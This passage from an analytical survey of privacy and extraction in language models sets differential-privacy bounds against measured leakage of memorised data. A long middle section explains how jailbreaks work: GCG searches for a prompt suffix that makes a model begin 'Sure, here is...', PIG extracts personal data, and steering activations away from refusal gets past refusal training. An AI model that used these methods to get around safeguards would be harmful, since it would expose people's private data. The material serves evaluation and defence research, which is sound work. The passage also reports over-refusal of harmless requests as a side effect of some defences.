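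The other half of the separation result is not in dispute: a model can resist extraction without satisfying DP. For example, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) scored passages of *The Da Vinci Code* under Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data included the book, and used a recent book by the same author as a control. By that comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A probability of 10⁻²¹ can be strong evidence that a passage was memorised, yet sampling that passage at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

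### Counting queries

To measure absolute risk directly, Liu and colleagues define (l, b)-inextractability. A model behind an API has this property if any attacker needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to make it emit any string of at least l tokens from a protected set. At b = 0 a single query can be enough, while b = 20 means about a million queries. The most easily extracted string in the set determines b. If each query has probability p* of producing that string, then b = log₂(1/p*), which is again min-entropy, but measured for an attacker who can query the model.

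The definition assumes that the attacker wants one particular string. An attacker who will accept any of M protected strings may need up to log₂ M fewer bits. If the set contains a million phone numbers and an attacker needs 30 bits to get a particular one, getting any one of them could take only 10 bits, or about a thousand queries.

Since nobody can try every attack, the team runs each protected text through the model once and records the rank the model gives each true token. A user who can restrict sampling to the top r tokens and flatten their probabilities has up to a 1/r chance of drawing the token of rank r. The estimated chance of extracting a string is the product of these fractions. If the digits of 0147 have ranks 1, 3, 2 and 1, the estimate is 1/6, or 2.6 bits.

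This is deliberately pessimistic, because only someone who already knows the number could choose those settings. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a random nine-digit number, so the right digit at each position is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The estimate then averages about 20 bits, or roughly a million queries, although guessing blindly actually takes 30 bits, or a billion queries. A low b for a short string of digits is therefore weak evidence that anything has leaked.

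The estimate may also be too optimistic because it assumes that the best prompt is the text that came before the string in training, a problem that matters more for optimised prompts. In a test on 200 Enron passages with a fine-tuned GPT-2, prompt optimisation used hundreds of times more queries and barely did better than the 50 tokens that originally preceded the passage. Using all the preceding text worked best. But this was one optimisation method on one small model, and a better search could invalidate the estimate, though not the DP bound, which holds for any search.

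In the experiments on defences, instruction tuning combined with extra training against verbatim copying cut the share of book text extractable from Llama-3.1-8B at b = 32 from 20% to 0.4%. Restricting the API as well cut it to 0.03%. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Enron with DP also reduced extraction, but tightening ε didn't reduce it by orders of magnitude, especially for strings of ten tokens. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reflecting their theorem.

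They may well be right, since the theorem concerns strings that are easy to predict. If so, the model could have produced much of the text that remained extractable without training on the emails. Cooper and colleagues measured how common this is on Wikipedia. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages from after its training cutoff, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For 50-token passages the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A flat extraction rate on ten-token strings could therefore mean either that DP failed to protect the emails or that the model could predict the strings without them.

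### The bound read backwards

Che and colleagues answer with their bound, which keeps extraction at or below a tolerated risk τ whenever the baseline guess rate κ is at or below a threshold. For pure ε-DP and τ up to 50%, that threshold is e^−ε τ. So if a DP model leaks a secret more often than τ, κ must have been above the threshold. This argument covers every counterexample that fits their game, including any not yet built.

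They illustrate this with a simulation in which the private release was a set of noisy counts with ε = 1. An attacker who could name four candidates recovered a secret from a skewed distribution 41% of the time. Naming the four most likely values without seeing the release would have worked 35.5% of the time, so most of the attacker's success came from the skew rather than the release. When the secret was drawn evenly from about a thousand values, the attacker succeeded 1% of the time.

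The term "high baseline" can be misleading, though. At ε = 8 and a tolerated risk of 1%, the threshold from the previous section is 18.2 bits, so even a random five-digit code counts as guessable. With a loose privacy budget, the range of secrets for which Che and colleagues agree that DP may fail is large, and it includes secrets that most people would consider safe.

The argument leaves other differences between the two games, and Che and colleagues state that they aren't equivalent. Their attacker has to guess an unknown secret and is limited in the number of candidates, not prompts, and their bound is an average over possible secrets. In the game of Liu and colleagues, each query counts against the attacker, who wins as soon as the API emits a protected string in any context. The result of that game depends on the worst string in the set, which needn't be secret.

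Some attacks fit both games, such as an attempt to obtain one person's unknown account number. Because emission in any context includes emission after one fixed prefix, the baseline in the query-counting game is at least as high as in the other game, so a leak that carries over still involves a guessable secret. An attack doesn't carry over if the attacker already has the text and only wants to know whether the model will print it, because there is nothing to guess and κ has no useful meaning. For such text, a small ε doesn't guarantee anything about b, and no theorem from either group provides a guarantee.

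### An account number and a much-copied phone number

The first case is a random nine-digit account number that appears in one record. For a model trained with ε = 2 and δ = 0, the cap was 7.4 in a billion. The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper gives the same figure, because p₀ is far below 30%, where their objection starts.

The cap also applies to repeated queries, because n replies with one candidate each amount to a list of n guesses. After a million replies, the chance that the number has come up is at most 0.74%, and an attacker needs at least 68 million replies for a 50% chance. DP limits the absolute risk here because the number was already hard to guess and training could raise its probability only slightly.

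Now suppose that 5,000 web pages carry Ilse Varga's phone number, each in its own unit of privacy. In the game of Che and colleagues, removing one page leaves 4,999 others for the attacker to use, so κ is close to 1 and the cap is useless. Removing all 5,000 pages doesn't help either, since the combined ε is then 10,000. In the query-counting game, b may be zero, so neither theory guarantees that the model won't reveal the number.

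In practice, DP training may still stop a model from reproducing a number that is repeated far too often for the formal guarantee to be useful. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. They tested four models of one to two billion parameters by prompting them with the text that came before each item. Without DP, Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9% of the items with five copies and 88.1% of those with ten. With DP-SGD at ε = 5 per training example, none of the four models reproduced any item in 9,600 attempts, nor did they when ten random samples were drawn for each item. For an item with 50 copies, the combined ε is 250, which is so large that the guarantee places no meaningful limit on extraction.

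Some of that protection may reflect poor learning. DP training reduced one of the four models to 32% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which is about chance with three possible answers. Gemma-2-2B is better evidence because it still scored 74%, down from 87%. Noor and colleagues didn't try adaptive prompts, and 50 copies are far fewer than 5,000. DP-SGD lets a model learn what enough examples have in common, so the model should learn a phone number if there are enough copies of it.

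### Whether emitting the copied number is a leak

By the reasoning behind DP, a model that produces a phone number found on 5,000 pages has not leaked private data. The guarantee concerns the effect of including a single record, and leaving out any one of those pages would change almost nothing. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) similarly separates text that a model produces because of a particular prefix from text that is likely after almost any prefix. This reasoning seems right if Ilse Varga's number is the club's booking line, because the club published it so that people would call, and a model that can't supply it is merely less useful.

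But suppose strangers posted her private number during a harassment campaign and others copied it. She contributed none of the 5,000 records, and each new copy makes her situation worse and weakens the formal protection. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) objects to DP because one person's information often appears in many other people's text, while DP protects only information with clear borders. An absolute measure registers the danger, but it would give the booking line the same score, so somebody still has to decide which numbers belong in the protected set. The harm depends on how the number got onto those pages, which neither ε nor b captures.

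A relative measure can also count the number as leaked if it uses a different baseline. Cooper and colleagues call a string extractably memorised if it is more probable than comparable strings with no copy in the training data, and if it is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. Ilse Varga's number would be clearly more probable than phone numbers absent from the training data. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the comparison should leave out one page containing the number or every such page.

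The same problem arises in copyright, where a popular passage may occur in thousands of documents. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that DP gives a form of protection against copying if the dataset meets a deduplication requirement. A developer could likewise remove repeated phone numbers before training, so that each remains in only one unit and the one-record cap applies. That would give Ilse Varga real protection in the harassment case, but it would also make the model less likely to learn the booking line.

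## Controlled attacks on refusal-trained models

No theorem limits what a prompt can get out of a refusal-trained model, so the evidence on refusal training comes from experiments. Researchers attack a model and count how often it does what its developer trained it to decline. Most of these experiments test requests for harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, and only a few test requests for personal data.

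### How a program searches for a jailbreak

Suppose an attacker has downloaded a model that has memorised Ilse Varga's phone number but declines to give it out. The attacker can't search directly for a prompt that makes the model print 0147, because those digits are what the attacker wants to learn. But it is easy to guess how a compliant reply would begin, perhaps with "Sure, here is Ilse Varga's number". The search therefore tries to make that opening likely, by minimising the loss

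L(prompt) = −log Pr(compliant opening | prompt)

The loss is about 9.2 if the model gives the opening a probability of one in 10,000, and 0.7 if the probability is one in two. It doesn't depend on whether the model then gives the right number. The method relies on the model continuing once it has begun to comply. Models often do, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

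The attacker adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the request and uses a program to improve it. Tokens are discrete, so the program can't adjust them by small amounts the way training adjusts weights. Instead, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token replacement would change the loss. These estimates are rough, so the program runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process with the new string. The final string is often gibberish to a human reader.

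Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Its components already existed, but earlier automated searches had been unreliable against chat models. With a separate search for each request, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B attempt 99 of 100 harmful tasks and Llama-2-7B-Chat 56 of 100. The team also searched for a single string that worked on 25 requests. The string found for Llama 2 also worked on 84% of requests not used in the search.

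Some of these strings also worked on closed models whose weights the team didn't have. When the team tried several strings per request, GPT-3.5 complied with 87% of requests, GPT-4 with 47% and Claude 2 with 2%. Without the strings, GPT-3.5 complied with 2% and GPT-4 with 8%.

In a different test, GCG optimised prompts to elicit an exact harmful sentence instead of a compliant opening, and Vicuna produced the sentence 88% of the time. Such a search can therefore make a model output text that the attacker already has, whether or not the model memorised it.

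### Newer models and better searches

GCG does much worse against some newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on three open models with the same harmful requests. It succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The team attributes the decline to model size, but the three models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. The search also used only about a thirteenth as many candidate strings as the original work, so the weakness of the attack may explain the 4.0% as much as the model's resistance does.

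The choice of search algorithm can greatly affect an attack's success rate. *Claudini* (2026) reports success rates of at most 48% for existing gradient-based methods and up to 80% for methods that AI agents devised, against a related OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content.

Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. A common shortcut is to count every reply that lacks a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". By that count, GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time on the small Qwen model, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether each reply was actually harmful. Many replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Similarly, a model that answers a request for a phone number can invent one.

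Prompts can be optimised without gradients. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the prompt's text, which don't need the model's weights.

### Optimised prompts for personal data

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, adapted GCG to personal data. PIG starts from examples in which someone asks for the same kind of data about other people and receives it, whereas GCG starts from arbitrary tokens. Guided by gradients, PIG then changes tokens in these examples until the reply contains something that looks like the requested data. The team attacked four open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) and two closed ones (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5), all from 2023 or 2024.

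PIG's highest success rates come from tests on data that was never in any training set. The tests used a public benchmark called TrustLLM. The team put made-up phone numbers, social security numbers and similar details in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Some system prompts also told the model to keep the data private. With that instruction, Llama 3 revealed the data 0.7% of the time when asked directly and 99.6% of the time when attacked with PIG. For the closed models, the team reused prompts that had worked on the open ones. GPT-4o revealed the data 97% of the time without the privacy instruction and 77% with it, while the rates for Claude 3.5 were 86% and 31%. These results show that PIG can overcome refusals, but the models only had to copy text from the system prompt, and DP training doesn't protect data that reaches a model after training.

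These tests show that a refusal rate can overstate how well a safeguard protects private data. When the system prompt contained the privacy instruction, an automatic classifier labelled 94.3% of Llama 2's replies to PIG as refusals, but 91.4% of the replies contained the private data. In one example, the model stated a (made-up) private key in full and then apologised for being unable to share it.

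To test the extraction of training data, the team used the Enron emails, which it assumed the four open models had been trained on. Each prompt asked for the email address that belonged to a name. When the prompts included no examples of other people's addresses, PIG eliminated refusals, and every reply contained something that looked like an email address, but none of the addresses was correct. Refusal was therefore not the only obstacle to extraction in this test. The models may not have stored the addresses, or the prompts may have failed to draw them out.

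Success rates were much higher when the prompt included five pairs of names and addresses. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the exact address. The column for hand-written jailbreaks covers 29 known techniques, such as rephrasing or encoding a request.

| Model | Direct request | GCG | Hand-written jailbreaks | PIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.5% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 62.5% |
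| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 25.0% | 51.5% | 47.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.0% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 25.0% | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| Average | 24.6% | 28.8% | 51.0% | 51.9% |

On average, PIG doubled the success rate of a direct request. But the hand-written jailbreaks did almost as well, and on two of the four models they did better, so a user without access to gradients could have obtained most of these addresses. It is also unclear how many of the addresses were memorised, because a model can infer a company's address format from five examples, and the study included no comparison model that had not been trained on the Enron emails.

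### Changing the model's internal state

An attacker who has a model's weights can change its activations while it runs, without changing the prompt. Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, using questions about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures. They chose people whose orientation was publicly known so that they could check the answers. Without steering, the share of answers that disclosed an orientation ranged from 1.5% to 84% across seven open models.

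For three of the models, the team trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activations whether it was about to refuse. Each classifier looked at one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text. The best classifiers predicted refusals quite well before the model began its reply. The team then shifted the activations of the most predictive heads away from refusal and let the model answer the unchanged question. They tried 66 combinations of shift strength and number of heads, and counted a person's data as disclosed if at least one combination produced a disclosure.

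| Model | People whose orientation the model had not disclosed when asked | Disclosed after steering | Disclosed and judged true by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 (82%) | 505 (66%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 301 | 289 (96%) | 260 (86%) |
| GLM-4 9B | 264 | 212 (80%) | 146 (55%) |

The evidence that these disclosures were true is much weaker than the evidence that they occurred. GPT-4o-mini labelled 911 of them true, but it can make mistakes about people's lives, so the team also checked answers by hand. They stopped after confirming ten true disclosures for each model, or 30 of the 911.

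A model can also often guess an attribute that has only a few common values, especially in 66 attempts. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 66 replies to believe. Some confirmed answers included the name of the person's partner, which is far harder to guess and so is better evidence that the model memorised it.

Steering requires more access than a prompt gives, so ordinary chatbot users can't do it, but prompts can have a similar effect indirectly. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured how strongly harmful requests activated the direction that controls refusal inside a model. Six jailbreak methods all weakened this activation, by up to 83%.

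### Whether hidden data is still in the model

When a model stops giving out an email address, the address may be gone from its weights or only harder to extract. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sleeping Secrets* with six models of up to four billion parameters. They trained each model on 3,000 pairs of names and real Enron email addresses, then continued training it on Wikipedia text until it recalled fewer of the addresses. They did not use refusal training, so the study is only indirect evidence about data that a model refuses to give out.

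The attacker in this study has the model's weights but no real name–address pairs. The attacker prompts the model for addresses, keeps the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not they are correct, and fine-tunes the model on them. On a set of 100 target addresses, this increased the number recalled by 6 to 21 in all six models. The largest increase was in GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63.

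To test whether fine-tuning had simply made the models better at guessing addresses from names, the team trained a second copy of GPT-2 Medium in the same way but without the 100 targets, and applied the same weight changes to it. This copy produced 13 correct addresses both before and after the change. The original model's 21 extra addresses therefore depended on having seen the targets, so the Wikipedia training had not removed all information about them. In a further test, the attack used only names that appeared nowhere in the original data, and none of the answers it trained on matched a target address. The number of correct addresses from GPT-2 Medium still rose from 42 to about 57.

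The 13 correct answers from the second copy show that these addresses were easy to guess. The team had derived each name from the address, so an address beginning "alice.smith" belonged to "Alice Smith". When they replaced the real addresses with random strings, the model at first recalled 95% of the strings, then 1% after the Wikipedia training, and the attack never raised this above 2%. Ilse Varga's phone number is more like a random string than like an address built from her name, so this attack would probably not recover it after the same kind of training.

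A model may still hold personal data after an attack fails to extract it. In a test with addresses from outside Enron, fine-tuning on the model's own answers raised recall only from 46.0% to 46.7%. Fine-tuning on genuine pairs for other people raised it to 80.7%, though part of that gain may come from better guessing.

The attack also failed after unlearning, a type of training that directly suppresses chosen answers. Two versions of GPT-2 Medium trained this way still gave out 71% and 32% of the target addresses, and the attack left both figures essentially unchanged. This was one unlearning method on one small model, and many addresses could still be extracted without the attack, but the result suggests that suppressing particular answers may resist the attack better than burying them under unrelated text.

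Under DP, it wouldn't matter whether the data was hidden or gone, because fine-tuning a model on its own answers is post-processing.

### How much better refusal training can get

The results so far come from models with fairly ordinary safety training. Some newer methods resist optimised prompts far better. Coalson and Hong compared five such methods on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They ran GCG separately against every defended model, which is a harder test than reusing strings found for the undefended version.

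A model's refusals often depend on a single direction in its activations, which is a weakness. One training method addresses this by finding that direction, blocking it, and training the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then looks for the direction the model now relies on, blocks it along with those found earlier, and trains again, for up to ten rounds. In Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% when each training round had blocked only the latest direction.

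The table compares this method, called fail-closed alignment, with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. The last three columns show the share of 50 harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model still answered. A lower share means users face more needless refusals.

| Model | GCG success, original | GCG success, latent adversarial | GCG success, fail-closed | Harmless requests answered, original | Harmless requests answered, latent adversarial | Harmless requests answered, fail-closed |
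|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 72% | 10% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.5% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 98% | 60% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 98% | 76% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 94% | 86% | 96% |

These are large improvements. Across all five models and six kinds of attack, the average success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed alignment and 2.1% with latent adversarial training. A simpler method, which trains models to break off after a harmful beginning, averaged 11.1% and barely affected GCG on Qwen2.5 14B. Protection was uneven, and an attack that scrambles the words of a request still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B with fail-closed alignment. All the requests in the tests were for harmful content, so the results don't show how well these methods would protect personal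 data such as phone numbers.

Testers of commercial systems often measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in that time for requests about biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined.

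In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of the institute's researchers, said the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He attributed such gains to engineering effort, since a model's general capability hardly predicted how well it resisted. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If developers put less effort into protecting personal data than into preventing biological attacks, the 40-fold figure will overstate how hard it is to extract a phone number.

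### Why a refusal rate is not an upper limit

If a developer tries 200 attack prompts and the model refuses them all, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of further prompts from the same source will succeed. This bound doesn't apply to prompts from a different search, and an attacker needs only one that works. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² strings of twenty tokens, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

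The best attack found in a test gives a lower limit on what the best possible attack could achieve, whereas a DP bound gives an upper limit. The two figures therefore aren't comparable, even if both are 1%.

Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks can succeed far more often than a defence's original tests suggest. They took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks the model. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The team then chose and tuned an attack for each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated rewriting or human testers, and most of the success rates rose above 90%. For two defences that emphasise the user's real instructions, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search against the same model and defence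 succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Making attacks require more computing power isn't a reliable defence either. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption is if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours. By that standard, increasing the time needed for a jailbreak from 10 minutes to 7 hours makes casual misuse less likely but doesn't stop a determined attacker, especially one who can share the prompt afterwards.

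The same caution applies to the low rates that Coalson and Hong measured. All six of their attacks were existing methods, mostly run with default settings, although three, including GCG, adapted to each defended model. An attack designed to defeat fail-closed alignment might succeed more often. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke included Circuit Breakers, another method that retrains a model's internal states, and its developers had also tested it against the attacks available at the time.

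## When an optimised prompt counts as extraction

Suppose a researcher who already knows Ilse Varga's phone number searches for a prompt that makes a model print it, and the search succeeds. This looks like extraction, but the model may never have seen the number. The search minimised

L(prompt) = −log Pr(555-0147 | prompt)

This loss includes the number, so at every step the search kept the tokens that made those digits more likely. The information may therefore have come from the prompt itself.

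Even a short prompt can encode a phone number. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token prompts, or about a hundred for every seven-digit number. A model won't pair prompts with numbers that neatly, so a real search may need a longer prompt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes an argument that extracted text must be in the model's parameters because "There is nowhere else it could be". This is convincing if whoever wrote the prompt didn't know the text, but if the search used the text in its loss, the prompt itself could encode the text.

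The cap on extraction doesn't cover such searches. Che and colleagues prove the cap for attacks they call secret-oblivious, whose prompts, decoding and final guesses may depend on the model and on public text around the secret, but not on the secret itself. Someone who planted the secret can also run a secret-oblivious attack, as long as they use their knowledge only to score the result. The proof needs this condition because it assumes that an attack on a model trained without the record succeeds with probability at most κ, the baseline guess rate. A search that uses the number may succeed on that model nearly every time.

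The DP guarantee still applies, because the prompt search is post-processing of the trained model. The search's success rate on models trained with the record is at most e^ε times its rate on models trained without the record, plus δ.

### What the search aims for

A jailbreak search that optimises a prompt only for a compliant opening doesn't use the secret, so if the model then produces the secret, it does so from memory or by guessing. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used this kind of attack on a Llama 2 model that another team had trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts, which contained no information about the correct answers, elicited 57% of them from the original model and 50% after the unlearning.

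Other searches reward any reply that looks like personal data, so a high score shows only that the model can write something in the right format. In the PIG test, for example, none of the email-like strings was correct.

Finding a prompt that makes a model output one known string is the weakest evidence that the model memorised it. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that optimised prompts "can elicit any output", including text that was not in the model's training data.

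Researchers can also use the correct answers after the search, when they choose which prompt to report. If they try 128 prompts and report the best one, they have used the answers to identify it. A real attacker couldn't do that, but could choose prompts by testing them on other people whose details are already known.

### Controls

The most direct control is to repeat the prompt search on a model trained in the same way but without the record. Carlini and colleagues rejected definitions of memorisation based on such comparisons because they can require training hundreds or thousands of models. But one control model can be enough for many records. *Sleeping Secrets* used one for its 100 target addresses.

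An easier control is to test the same model on strings that were not in its training data, as Cooper and colleagues did with books and Wikipedia passages. They show why this is needed with an absurd attack that asks the model to repeat a passage given in the prompt. OLMo 2 32B Instruct copied 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff, so copying a passage was not evidence that the model had memorised it.

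For Ilse Varga's number, a researcher could draw 99 random numbers that also start with 555, give each the same search budget, and compare the final losses. If the model had never seen her number, it would have the lowest loss of the 100 only about one time in a hundred. The random numbers have to resemble hers in everything except membership in the training data. A number like 555-1234 would be a poor comparison, because the model may produce it easily for other reasons. If her number doesn't stand out, the model may still have memorised it in a way this search doesn't reveal.

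If an attack never used the secret and there is a good estimate of κ, evaluators can compare the attack's success rate with κ directly and don't need a control model. If the attack produces a list of addresses without a particular target, the first check is whether those addresses occur in the training data.

### Prompts shorter than the string

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to solve the known-target problem by limiting the prompt's length. In their definition, a model has memorised a string from its training data if a prompt with fewer tokens than the string makes the model output it exactly. The adversarial compression ratio is the string's length divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, so a memorised string scores above 1. They estimated the ratio with a gradient search that shortens the prompt after each success, because nobody can try every prompt.

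By this test, the open model Pythia-1.4B had memorised 47 of 100 famous quotations, but none of 100 random token strings and none of a sample of news sentences published after its training. The test also showed that some fixes were superficial. After 16 steps of training to forget made-up author profiles, a small model could no longer complete any of the chosen answers exactly, but a considerable share of them still passed the compression test.

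The result for random strings is weaker evidence than it seems, because random strings would almost always fail the test, whatever the model. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and each prompt produces only one output when the model always picks the most likely token. Prompts shorter than n tokens can therefore produce at most about one in 50,000 of all n-token strings.

This counting argument doesn't work for phone numbers, because each digit has only ten possible values. A seven-digit number with one token per digit passes the test if a six-token prompt produces it, and there are far more six-token prompts than seven-digit numbers. The news sentences are a better check, but 11% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of the famous quotations also passed, and most of those paraphrases were presumably not in the training data.

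Cooper and colleagues later ran the search on Llama 2 13B for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. They found a 22-token prompt that produced the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. The prompt contained many of the remark's own words.

However, their criterion was looser than the original. It required an average probability of 0.9 per token, which over 23 tokens can mean as little as a 9% chance of producing the whole remark. They had relaxed it because, in 11 of 16 runs, the published code reported success for prompts that failed to reproduce the target when the model generated text. The Brunson result therefore doesn't strictly refute the original definition, but it makes a ratio just above 1 hard to trust without a matched control.

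### What the attacker already knows

An attacker without the secret may still have useful information about it. Two studies by Nakka, Frikha and colleagues measured how much this helps, using GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on the Enron emails. *PII-Compass* (2024) tested the extraction of phone numbers for 1,952 people, and *PII-Scope* (2025) tested the extraction of email addresses for 308 people. The table shows the success rate with one query per person, using the best prompt of each kind.

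| What the attacker has | Phone numbers (*PII-Compass*) | Email addresses (*PII-Scope*) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | About 0.15% | 3.9% |
| Names and details of other people | 0.36% | About 8% |
| Training text that preceded another person's details | 0.92% | About 8% |
| Training text that preceded this person's details | Up to 6% | 21.4% |

Prompting with the text that came before the personal data in the original document worked about forty times as well as a hand-written prompt for phone numbers, and more than five times as well for email addresses. But someone who has that text will often have the rest of the document too, and so won't need the model.

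An attacker is more likely to have text about other people, and this text becomes more useful with repeated queries. In *PII-Compass*, prompts that began with such text produced the right phone number at least once for 3.9% of people with 128 queries and for 6.9% with 2,308. *PII-Scope* found that repeated and varied queries raised extraction rates up to fivefold.

When an attack counts as successful if the right answer appears at least once, the attacker can still be left with a long list of candidates. The length of that list is the number of guesses, m, in the bound on extraction, and here it could be as high as 2,308. If the attacker already knew all but the last four digits, that many different guesses would include the right one 23% of the time without any model. If all ten digits were unknown and random, they would almost never include it.

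Email addresses are easier to guess. *PII-Scope*, the preprint of the second study (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024), explains that the 3,333 people in the original benchmark shared only 404 email domains. The part before the @ sign usually followed one of a few patterns, so anyone who knew the domain could find the address almost trivially. The team therefore kept only one person per domain. This makes the test fairer, but without a control model it is still unclear how many of the correct addresses GPT-J had memorised.

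The text before a phone number can also contain most of the number. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted three multilingual models with the 100 tokens that preceded personal details in 32 languages. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. When it got a phone number right, the prompt already contained about 85% of the number on average, compared with 18% when it got one wrong. Many of the prompts contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two.

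Luo and colleagues conclude that such cues explain reported leaks better than memorisation does. Their evidence is strong for phone numbers but weaker for email addresses. An address built from a person's name overlaps with that name whether or not the model has memorised the address, so a test that excludes overlapping cases will also exclude some memorised addresses.

### Real addresses and plausible ones

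In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-Neo-1.3B 5,000 prompts that led up to an email address or phone number. They checked its replies against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron part of the training data. On average, the replies contained 1,632 different email-like strings, of which 27 were in the reference list, and 939 phone numbers, of which 15 were. Counting everything in the right format would have given totals about 60 times the verified counts. But the verified counts are a lower limit, because the team didn't check for real details from other parts of the training data.

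The same study found leakage that cues in the prompt can't explain. Given only a blank email header, with no name or address, GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 real addresses per 5,000 prompts. Prompting it with the first twelve words of real emails raised the average only to 413. Most of the leaked addresses appeared many times in the training data. Across all the models and prompts, the team recovered 27% of the addresses that appeared at least 50 times, but only 3 of the 1,806 that appeared once.

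A match with the training data doesn't prove that the model memorised the string. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a model can produce a real address by following a company's usual pattern. They still count this as a leak, since it exposes a real person's contact details.

Phone numbers raise the same difficulty. If the model had produced 939 ten-digit strings at random, the chance of even one match with the list would have been about 1 in 400. But if a company uses 5,000 of the 10,000 numbers on one exchange, a model that outputs the exchange's first six digits and then four random ones will match a company number half the time.

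### A correct address from both models

Suppose an attacker optimises a prompt to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, without using Ilse Varga's email address in the optimisation. A model trained with DP at ε = 2 replies with her correct address. Researchers repeat the search on a control model trained without her record, and it also gives the correct address. Both models could have learned the club's usual address format from other members' records.

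DP limits the difference between success rates over many training runs, so one success on each model is not evidence of a violation. Suppose the researchers estimate these rates by training 100 models with her record and 100 without it. The search obtains the address from 90 of the models trained with the record and 85 of those trained without it. Ignoring sampling error, the failure rate is 10% with the record and 15% without it. At ε = 2, adding the record can reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most 7.4, from 15% to about 2%. The observed 10% is well within the guarantee, and a failure rate of 3% (a success rate of 97%) would also satisfy it.

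Solving the extraction bound for the baseline guess rate leads to the same conclusion. With δ = 0, 90% success would count against the guarantee only if the baseline rate were below about 26%, but judging by the control models, it is probably at least 85%.

If the search had used her address in its loss, it might have succeeded on all 200 models. The two success rates would then be equal, which is consistent even with ε = 0.

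For a random nine-digit account number that appears in a single record, the cap on the chance of extraction is much lower, only a few in a billion. If an attack believed to have no access to the number guessed it correctly on its only try, that would be strong evidence that the training code has a bug, that the number was in more records than counted, or that the attack did have access to it.

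## Controlled attacks on models trained with differential privacy

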